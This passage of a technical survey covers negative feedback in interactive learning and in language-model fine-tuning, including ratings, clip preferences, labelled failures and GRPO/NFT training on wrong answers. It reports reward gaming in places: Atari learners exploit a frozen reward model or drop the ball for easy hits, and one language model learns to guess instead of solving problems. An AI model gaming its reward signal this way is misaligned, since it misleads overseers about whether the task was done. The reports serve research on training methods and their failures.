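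The teacher may not have seen the action that gets the −1. In PVP's driving tasks, the participants had no time to look at each proposed action, so the screen did not show it and they judged the car's movement instead. While they held the button down, every action the learner proposed also got a target of −1, although nobody had judged those actions individually. If the learner proposed the same action as the person, that action would have targets of both +1 and −1, and the best fit would be 0.

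Silence is ambiguous too, because the teacher may approve, may have missed a mistake, or may not have thought it worth correcting. HG-DAgger does not train on steps without an intervention. PVP treats these steps as matching the teacher's preferences, though it does not give them a target value of +1. RLIF gives them a reward of 0, compared with −1 for a step that leads to an intervention.

Peng and colleagues bound the harm from missed mistakes during training. Let $\kappa$ be the probability, at each step, that the learner's action is undesired and the person does not intervene. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the person's own action is undesired, and $\psi$ the share of steps under human control. The expected discounted number of undesired actions is then at most

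$$\frac{\kappa+\epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

The bound is 1.37 when $\kappa$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and $\psi$ is 0.37, its value in the MetaDrive keyboard experiment. Missed mistakes account for 1.0 of this. The bound applies only while a person is supervising, so it does not limit how often the learner repeats those mistakes when it later drives alone.

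## Judging the learner's own actions: ratings, preferences and labelled failures

To correct a learner, a teacher usually has to know what the learner should have done instead, and in some tasks this is too difficult. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) gives the examples of piloting a helicopter, which takes an expert, and controlling a robot with more moving parts than a simple interface can handle. A person who can do neither may still be able to judge whether the learner did well.

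### Ratings as labels for actions

In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, the learner takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In the simplest form, a new rating $h$ moves the prediction $\hat{H}(s,a)$ part of the way towards it:

$$\hat{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{H}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)$$

If all four predictions in the driving example start at 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a rating of −1 for accelerating lowers that action's prediction to −0.5, and the learner tries something else next time. Knox and Stone found that this made the learner explore enough on the tasks they tried, without any random actions. If the teacher presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention.

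TAMER doesn't add up future ratings the way reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. A learner that did so might repeatedly drift out of its lane to collect praise for coming back. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) notes that earlier studies often ran into such cycles when they treated ratings as rewards.

### The same "bad" under two readings

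MacGlashan and colleagues read a rating differently in their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH). They take it as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value of the actions the current policy would choose:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,b)$$

COACH has no model of the teacher. For a rating $f$, it adds $\alpha f\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the policy's parameters, so a positive rating makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

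Suppose braking is worth 3.0, steering left 2.5, steering right 1.0 and accelerating −20, whatever the learner's policy. The learner steers left and the teacher presses "bad". In TAMER, this means steering left is a poor action in that state. In COACH, it means steering left is worse than what the learner usually does there. If the learner brakes 90% of the time and otherwise steers left, the average value of its actions is 2.95, so steering left has an advantage of −0.45 and "bad" is the correct feedback. But if it accelerates 60% of the time, brakes 30% and steers left 10%, the average is −10.85. Steering left then has an advantage of 13.35, and the teacher should have pressed "good".

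Either algorithm can go wrong if the teacher intends the other meaning. A teacher who compares actions with the learner's habits might praise steering right early on, when the learner mostly accelerates, and criticise steering left later, when it mostly brakes. TAMER would then rank steering right above steering left, although steering right is worth less. A teacher who compares actions with the best one would call steering left "bad" even while the learner mostly accelerates. With a softmax policy and a step size of 0.1, COACH would then raise the score for accelerating by 0.06 and the score for braking by only 0.03, because it raises the other actions' scores in proportion to their current probabilities.

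To find out how people rate a learner's actions, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. They told each participant that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and it behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same safe but slow route. Participants rated the first step of this route on a scale from −50 to 50. Their average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

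The sign of a rating therefore depended on the learner's earlier behaviour, which is a problem for TAMER. The ratings don't match the advantage closely either. If they did, a dog that kept doing the same thing would have received about zero, and the dog that got worse would have received the lowest rating. Participants punished both, with no significant difference. People may also rate a poor action "good" because it is better than the last one, so only some ratings show the learner how far an action falls short of the best.

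MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH's basic update leads to a locally optimal policy if the ratings equal the advantages. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) finds that COACH can still behave sub-optimally with advantage ratings, and with two other kinds. It proves that a modified version, episodic COACH, converges for all three.

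The learner can also apply a rating to the wrong action. People respond about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a rating could arrive 6 to 24 decisions after the mistake. COACH assigns the rating to the action a fixed number of steps earlier and gives actions before that a smaller share. The right delay depends on the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked in its experiments. Its version of COACH allows only the ratings −1, 0 and 1, which give the direction of a change but not how serious the mistake was. In the original COACH, a teacher could press repeatedly to give a stronger rating.

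### Comparing clips of behaviour

A teacher who only picks the better of two clips doesn't need a fixed idea of what behaviour should score zero. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined such preferences with DQfD. The learner had no access to the game's score and got its rewards from a second network, the reward model, which learned from the comparisons.

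Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The teacher picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or discards the pair as impossible to compare. The reward model $\hat{r}$ assigns a reward to each observation $o$, and the predicted probability that the teacher prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{\sum_{o\in 1}\hat{r}(o)}}{e^{\sum_{o\in 1}\hat{r}(o)} + e^{\sum_{o\in 2}\hat{r}(o)}}.$$

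If the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first clip is 0.73. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to fit the teacher's choices.

The learner first trains on the demonstrations, then plays using the resulting policy to produce the first clips for the teacher to compare. After the reward model has trained on these comparisons, the learner trains on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards. It then alternates between playing and receiving new comparisons, while the margin loss still applies to the demonstrations.

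A preference can express criticism of the learner's behaviour, but it doesn't identify any particular one of the 25 actions as bad. The reward model doesn't receive the actions as input, because including them did not improve the results. If a car accelerates and then crashes, the reward model can learn to give the crash a low reward, and the temporal-difference loss has to pass this back to the decision to accelerate.

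### Results with and without demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues used nine Atari games and the human demonstrations that Hester and colleagues had collected for DQfD. Each learner played for 50 million steps and received at most 6,800 comparisons, and the researchers ran each setup three times. In most runs the teacher was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score. The table shows average scores with 6,800 simulated comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues give no exact scores for preferences alone in the last three games.

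| Game | Demonstrations | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | DQfD with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
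| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | – | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | – | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Ibarz and colleagues say in their abstract that the combined method beat pure imitation in seven games, but in their results section they say it did so in every game except Private Eye. In six games it won even with the smallest number of comparisons, about 1,100. They also report superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which imitating these demonstrations could not have produced.

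Demonstrations mattered most where rewards were hard to find. With preferences alone, the learner made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because its clips showed almost no behaviour worth preferring. In Q*bert, a learner with demonstrations and the fewest comparisons did better than one with all 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

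In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt the learner because the demonstrator played rather badly. Gradually removing the margin loss during training raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the loss had been helping.

The results in the combined column also rely on automatic labels. The researchers paired each of the learner's first clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and labelled the demonstration as better, without asking the teacher. The learner's clip is marked worse regardless of what it contains, so this is another default penalty on undemonstrated behaviour, not a judgement of what the learner did. The labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, but reduced the score in Breakout, where the demonstrator never used the best strategy, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

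### Where the learned reward did harm

In Private Eye, preferences seriously damaged performance unless the researchers added the automatic labels. When contractors gave the preferences instead of the program, the learner did better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Between 5% and 10% of the contractors' labels were mistakes, which made little difference in most games but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

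In the experiment most relevant to negative feedback, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new learner on it from scratch, with no further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learner found ways to earn high predicted rewards while its true score collapsed. This persistent exploitation did not occur when comparisons continued during training, because the teacher could mark an exploit as worse once it appeared in the clips. The teacher could not have done this with recordings made in advance, since nobody knew which exploits the learner would find.

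A comparison records which of two behaviours is better, but not by how much. Rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100, so the reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, the comparisons did not convey how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than continuing to shoot, and the learner never learned to surface.

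### Choosing between two actions in the same state

Frye and Feige (2019) ask the teacher, whom they call the parent, to compare actions more directly in *PARENTING*. In an unfamiliar state, the learner stops before acting and proposes two actions. The teacher can choose one, accept either or reject both. In familiar states, the learner acts by itself and records short clips. The teacher later compares pairs of clips that begin in the same state with different actions.

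The learner does not build a reward model. It trains its policy to predict the teacher's choices, so if the teacher prefers $a^+$ to $a^-$ in state $s$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi(a^+\mid s)+\pi(a^-\mid s)}.$$

Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.4 and brakes with probability 0.2, and the teacher chooses braking. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.33 and the loss is 1.10. A choice between steering left and accelerating would also show which of the two causes the crash, which an optimal expert's recordings did not reveal. The teacher could make this choice without knowing that braking is best.

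The algorithm, as Frye and Feige describe it, never trains on the reply "neither", although that seems to be the clearest negative feedback a teacher can give. "Neither" only makes the learner draw two new actions. The stored labels record only a preference for one action or a tie. The loss couldn't represent a rejection of both actions anyway, because it depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. Cutting the probabilities from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.02 would leave the loss at 1.10. The teacher's veto prevents the accident that time, but the learner may propose the same actions again. It also asks less often as a state becomes familiar, so it could later take one of them without asking.

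Frye and Feige tested the method in a small grid world where the learner must reach a goal without falling into water. They trained each learner 1,000 times, each time until it found the best policy. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Deaths in training | Questions before acting | Comparisons of clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 2,300 | – | – |
| Comparisons only | 47 | 0 | 51 |
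| Parenting, asks less often | 15 | 25 | 6 |
| Parenting, asks more often | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

The method in the last row needed about as many answers as the one in the second, but it almost eliminated deaths because the teacher answered before the learner acted. The teacher was a program that calculated the value of every action exactly and never made a mistake. Frye and Feige say future tests should relax the assumption of a perfect teacher. The program also compared actions with its own safe policy, so unlike COACH's teachers, it did not need to follow the learner's changing behaviour.

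A learner trained on feedback about single steps can plan no further ahead than its teacher. Frye and Feige therefore show the teacher longer clips as training proceeds, so that the teacher sees what an unfamiliar action leads to. In a gardening task, the teacher's own policy watered about two plants per episode. The learner came close to the score of ordinary reinforcement learning, which was above five.

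Frye and Feige avoid reward models partly because comparisons of equally long clips can't determine the average reward. In one of their grid worlds, a five-step path does irreversible damage and has a total reward of 0, while a safe seven-step path has a total of 1. Subtracting 1 from every step's reward wouldn't change the comparisons, but the totals would become −5 and −6, and the learner would choose the damaging path.

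### Failures that define which actions are allowed

A teacher or a program can also label recorded behaviour as a failure. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* uses positive and negative demonstrations to learn limits on the learner's actions. A network takes the current state as input and outputs several linear inequalities. A positive demonstration has to satisfy all of them, so its loss is the largest amount by which it breaks one. A negative demonstration has to break at least one, so its loss is the smallest amount by which it satisfies one.

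Suppose a car's throttle has a single upper limit, currently 0.3. A positive demonstration at 0.2 has no loss. A negative one at 0.25 is 0.05 below the limit and so still allowed, which gives it a loss of 0.05 and lowers the limit. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces any forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. Unlike the margin loss, it can forbid accelerating without affecting steering left, and the learner then uses rewards to choose among the remaining actions.

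In a maze test, a person recorded 500 routes with a mouse, which gave 7,228 positive steps. The researchers generated all 15,994 negative steps by finding actions that would have hit a wall or a hole, and by reversing the person's moves. Treating a reversed move as a failure is doubtful, since turning back is sometimes right. The learner started and finished with higher rewards with the constraints than without them.

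For harder tasks, a second policy practises recovering from states the learner has visited. If it survives for a set number of steps, the action that led to that state counts as positive. If it fails repeatedly, that action and all later ones in the recording count as negative. This can trace a crash back to an earlier decision without a teacher, but it requires an environment that can be reset to a chosen state, and a harmless action may be labelled negative if the recovery policy is still unskilled.

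*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) labels whole trajectories instead. A trajectory is good if its reward is high enough and its safety cost stays within a limit, and bad if its reward is too low or its cost too high. No person assigns the labels, although the theory also covers an outside judge who only reports which trajectories broke the rules. A classifier learns to separate the steps in bad trajectories from those in good ones and in the learner's current behaviour, and the learner moves away from the bad steps. Harmless steps in a bad trajectory get the same label as the step that made it bad, so the method depends on the harmless steps also appearing in good trajectories.

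A policy can avoid failures and still do poorly. In an example from Hoang and colleagues, a policy divides its time between four paths and earns 3.5 on average. Removing the one bad path and keeping the others in proportion raises this to 3.6. But a policy that always takes the safe path worth 3 also avoids the bad path, and it earns less than the original policy. In their experiments on two simulated robot tasks, their method likewise did worse with only good or only bad trajectories than with both. With both, it earned the highest reward of the safe methods on all six tasks they tried.

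### What each signal costs

A single demonstration identifies one of an Atari player's 18 actions as suitable. A "bad" rating rules out one action and leaves 17 candidates, so a learner that knows nothing else may need 17 ratings to find the right one. The learner also has to take each action before the teacher can rate it.

| Signal | Information about the learner's own action | Information about a better action | What the teacher has to do |
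|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | None | The expert's choice | Perform the task |
| Correction | It needed replacing, if the teacher was reacting to it | The replacement | Watch, and know what to do |
| Rating | Good or bad, by the teacher's standard | None | Watch and respond quickly |
| Preference between clips | One clip was worse, but not which action in it | The better clip, if it is good enough to copy | Judge outcomes afterwards |
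| Choice in the same state | Worse than one alternative | The chosen alternative, which may not be the best | Foresee the consequences of two actions |
| Labelled failure | The step or trajectory was unacceptable | None | Recognise failure, or write a rule for it |

The Atari experiments offer the easiest comparison of teachers' time. Ibarz and colleagues assume 750 comparisons an hour, so 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours. The demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took about 20 minutes. Teaching by preferences is slow because each answer provides little information, and they estimate that an hour of comparisons yields at most a few hundred bits. Adding demonstrations to preferences typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

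Knox and colleagues expected rating a learner to be less tiring than demonstrating, and the same two buttons work for every task, whereas demonstrations need new controls for each one. But after their pilot study they suspected that people learn what a good strategy looks like more easily by controlling the task than by watching it. They recommended that teachers perform an unfamiliar task themselves, or see somebody do it competently, before rating a learner on it.

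## Language models trained on demonstrated text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This fits the decision process used for driving. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the actions are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Developers typically begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect demonstrations, which are good answers written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to raise the probability of each token in those answers.

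### Token scores in place of Q-values

For each possible next token $a$, the network outputs a score $z(s,a)$, known as a logit. As with Q-values, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, written $\pi(a\mid s)$. As *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) sets out, supervised fine-tuning then minimises the average of

$$-\log\pi(a_E\mid s)$$

over the demonstrated tokens $a_E$. With $Q$ in place of $z$, this is the cross-entropy loss on Q-values, so it also lowers each undemonstrated token's score in proportion to its probability. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes direct use of the likeness: its method takes a language model's logits and continues training them as Q-values.

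Unlike a logit, a Q-value estimates future reward and must be consistent with the next state's Q-values under the Bellman equation. Supervised fine-tuning has no rewards and no Bellman constraint, so only a logit's size relative to the other logits in the same state matters. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the logits may therefore rank the next tokens well while implying an arbitrarily wrong value for the state. In DQfD, the temporal-difference losses trained the network to estimate state values.

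Suppose a user asks what they can safely mix with bleach, and the model is choosing between three one-word answers. The demonstrated answer is "Water". "Nothing" would be overcautious but harmless, while following "Ammonia" would produce a toxic gas. The model starts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. One update with a step size of 1, applied directly to the logits, raises the score of "Water" by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.25 each. The probabilities become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16.

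The harmless answer and the dangerous one have lost the same amount of probability, and repeating the demonstration would push both towards zero together. A real model has usually been trained on text about bleach before fine-tuning and may already assign "Ammonia" a low probability, but it didn't learn that from the demonstration.

### Two ways to lower the model's own answers

If the model writes its own answer and something judges it, training can lower that answer in particular. The simplest policy-gradient update changes the parameters $\theta$ by

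$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the advantage $A$ measures how much better the answer was than the model's usual answer to that prompt. COACH used the same update with a person's rating as $A$. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats supervised fine-tuning as a special case, in which a dataset supplies the tokens. Every demonstrated token then has an advantage of 1, and none can have a negative one.

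The second way is a preference loss. Given a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the prompt $x$, it is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

Cai and colleagues applied the same loss to driving corrections, with actions in place of whole answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known version of this loss for language models, also measures each probability relative to the one assigned by a fixed copy of the model.

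The table applies each update once to the original bleach example, with $A=-1$, $\beta=1$ and a step size of 1.

| | Water | Nothing | Ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Water" demonstrated | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| "Ammonia" written and penalised | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| "Water" preferred to "Ammonia" | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Only the last two updates separate the harmless answer from the dangerous one.

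In mathematics and programming, the judge is usually a program that checks the final answer. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on these checks, samples several answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. These checks are closer to an environment reward than to a teacher's negative feedback. They also give the whole answer a single score, so in a wrong answer, a correct first line gets the same penalty as the mistake that follows it.

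### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of this signal separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers per problem. One version learned only from its correct answers, with a reward of +1, and another only from its wrong answers, with a reward of −1. Versions trained with GRPO and PPO, another standard algorithm, learned from both.

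Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, then the percentage solved in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
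| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

With one attempt per problem, the model that was never rewarded for a correct answer did almost as well as the others. Zhu and colleagues explain that lowering the probability of a wrong token raises the others in proportion to their current probabilities. The method therefore works when the right answer is already fairly probable under the model, which is a reasonable assumption for a model specialised in mathematics. With 256 attempts, the model trained only on correct answers did worse than it had before this training, because its answers had become too similar. The AIME differences are small, since the test has only 30 problems, and a high score over 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer.

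Training a second model, Qwen3-4B, on wrong answers raised its one-attempt MATH score to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it reaches in its long-reasoning mode. Training on correct answers did not improve this model.

Later tests show that the result depends heavily on the starting model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three models. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Math on only correct answers or only wrong answers helped, but less than training it on both. For a model already fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, training on either kind alone made it worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress from wrong answers alone and eventually produced garbled text. With correct answers alone, it learned to guess without working through the problem. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B-Math, giving positive advantages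 half the weight of negative ones produced the best results.

### Working out the right answers from the wrong ones

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to use wrong answers in supervised learning. Their starting point is that the model's answers are a mixture of correct and wrong ones:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = r\,\pi^+ + (1-r)\,\pi^-$$

Here $r$ is the share of correct answers, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's distributions over correct and wrong answers. If a checker rejects only "Ammonia" in the bleach example, $r$ is 0.75 and $\pi^-$ puts all its probability on "Ammonia". Subtracting 0.25 from the probability of "Ammonia" and dividing the resulting probabilities by 0.75 gives 0.67 for "Water", 0.33 for "Nothing" and 0 for "Ammonia". This recovers the distribution over correct answers from the rejected ones, but it also requires the model's original probabilities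 and the value of $r$.

The method, negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), trains on correct answers in the usual way and uses this equation to train the same network on wrong ones. Chen and colleagues prove that its update is identical to GRPO's when the model trains on answers it has just produced. They compared NFT with rejection fine-tuning, which discards the wrong answers. Averaged over six mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.6 before training, 48.3 after rejection fine-tuning and 51.7 after NFT. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the scores were 29.6, 52.8 and 59.2. Both methods used a checker, so the gap between them measures how much training on the wrong answers adds over discarding them.

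### Pushing wrong answers down too hard

Training can raise a demonstrated token's probability only as far as 1, but it may push a wrong token down without limit, depending on the loss. The table shows how strongly three losses push down a wrong token's logit at different probabilities.

| Loss to minimise | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.50 | Probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log\pi$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
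| $-\log(1-\pi)$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| $\pi$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the sign reversed. *RIFT* (2026) shows that its loss has no minimum, so the optimiser can keep lowering a probability that is already tiny and ruin what the network learned from good data. The second pushes hardest on tokens the model is nearly certain of. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that these include punctuation and spaces, which appear in wrong answers as often as in right ones.

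Zhu and colleagues base their analysis on the third loss, which pushes only weakly at both ends. In their experiments, however, they divided $\pi$ by its value when the answer was sampled, which makes the initial push the same as in the first row. They also clipped the loss, so the push stops once a token has lost a fifth of its probability since sampling. Performance still declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone. Adding the correct answers back at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

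The probability that a penalised token loses can also go to the wrong tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the model writes the third and receives an advantage of −1. After one update with a step size of 1, the probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The second token has lost half its probability although it received no feedback, and the first has gained far more than the 0.01 that the third had to lose. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, call this the squeezing effect and argue that it limits how many new solutions a model can discover. Tang and colleagues found that one model showed both this effect and the seemingly contradictory one, in which wrong answers keep a model's output varied. Penalising wrong tokens made the output more varied when those tokens were likely and less varied when they were unlikely.

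Preference losses have a related weakness because they depend only on the gap between two answers. If the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.50 to 0.10 and that of the rejected one from 0.25 to 0.01, the loss improves from 0.41 to 0.10, even though other answers now hold 0.89 of the probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*, where training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The problem was worst when the network represented the two answers similarly, and removing such pairs from the data largely prevented it.

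GRPO can have the same problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalizing wrong answers can keep the probability of correct answers from rising, or lower it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) compares GRPO with a version that ignores wrong answers, and finds that including them can hinder the learning of correct ones. It recommends weakening the penalty on the harmful tokens rather than discarding wrong answers.

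The damage can be severe when a task has many steps. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), Wu, Xie and colleagues trained models to answer questions by searching a document collection several times. With Qwen2.5-7B, about 44% of the penalised intermediate steps were probably correct, judging by whether they retrieved only documents that successful attempts had also found. Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run, and the model trained with standard GRPO collapsed into producing garbled text after 28% of the planned training. Reducing the penalty on probably correct steps, balancing the two kinds of advantage and excluding a shared formatting token from training prevented the collapse and raised the average score from 49.2 to 56.7. Chance also affects whether training collapses. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) describes two runs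 with identical settings that favoured negative updates. One stayed fairly stable, while the other collapsed after about 78 steps.

### When only the rejections are reliable

Wrong answers are most useful when nobody can be sure which answers are right. A program that fails a test is faulty, but one that passes may still contain a bug the tests don't cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, checked programs that Qwen3-4B wrote. Of the programs that passed the public tests, 21% were still wrong on one benchmark, CodeContests, and 65% on another. Rewarding every pass would therefore reinforce many faulty programs.

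Xu and colleagues' method only lowers the probability of failed answers. It scales each penalty by the share of answers to the same question that passed, so a question with no passing answers causes no update. The penalty also fades once an answer has become less likely than it was in the original model. On CodeContests, the method solved 26.9% of problems in one attempt, compared with 25.0% for the untrained model and 37.2% for GRPO. With 512 attempts it solved 67.0%, compared with 51.1% for the untrained model and 48.5% for GRPO. Versions without the scaling did worse. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a basic limit of their approach, which is that a rejection identifies what to avoid but not what to do instead, as a demonstration would.

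### When good answers are enough

Much of the improvement in these experiments did not require negative updates. In the 32-billion-parameter test, Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of NFT's improvement to learning from correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct answers alone gave the best one-attempt scores on AIME 2025 and AMC23, though by small margins. A developer who wants one good answer per question might reasonably train on correct answers alone.

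The model itself produced these correct answers, and a checker rejected the rest, so they are not quite expert demonstrations. An expert's answers may contain steps the model would never produce, which could make them more informative or harder to imitate. The results are therefore better evidence for learning from good answers in general than for learning from any particular source.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a narrow behaviour so well that a negative signal adds little. In one of the single-token tests by Razin and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave the desired answer "Yes" a probability of 0.99 after one pass of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training with "No" as the rejected answer then reduced that probability to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Most of the tokens that gained probability were other spellings of "yes", so the meaning of the answer did not change.
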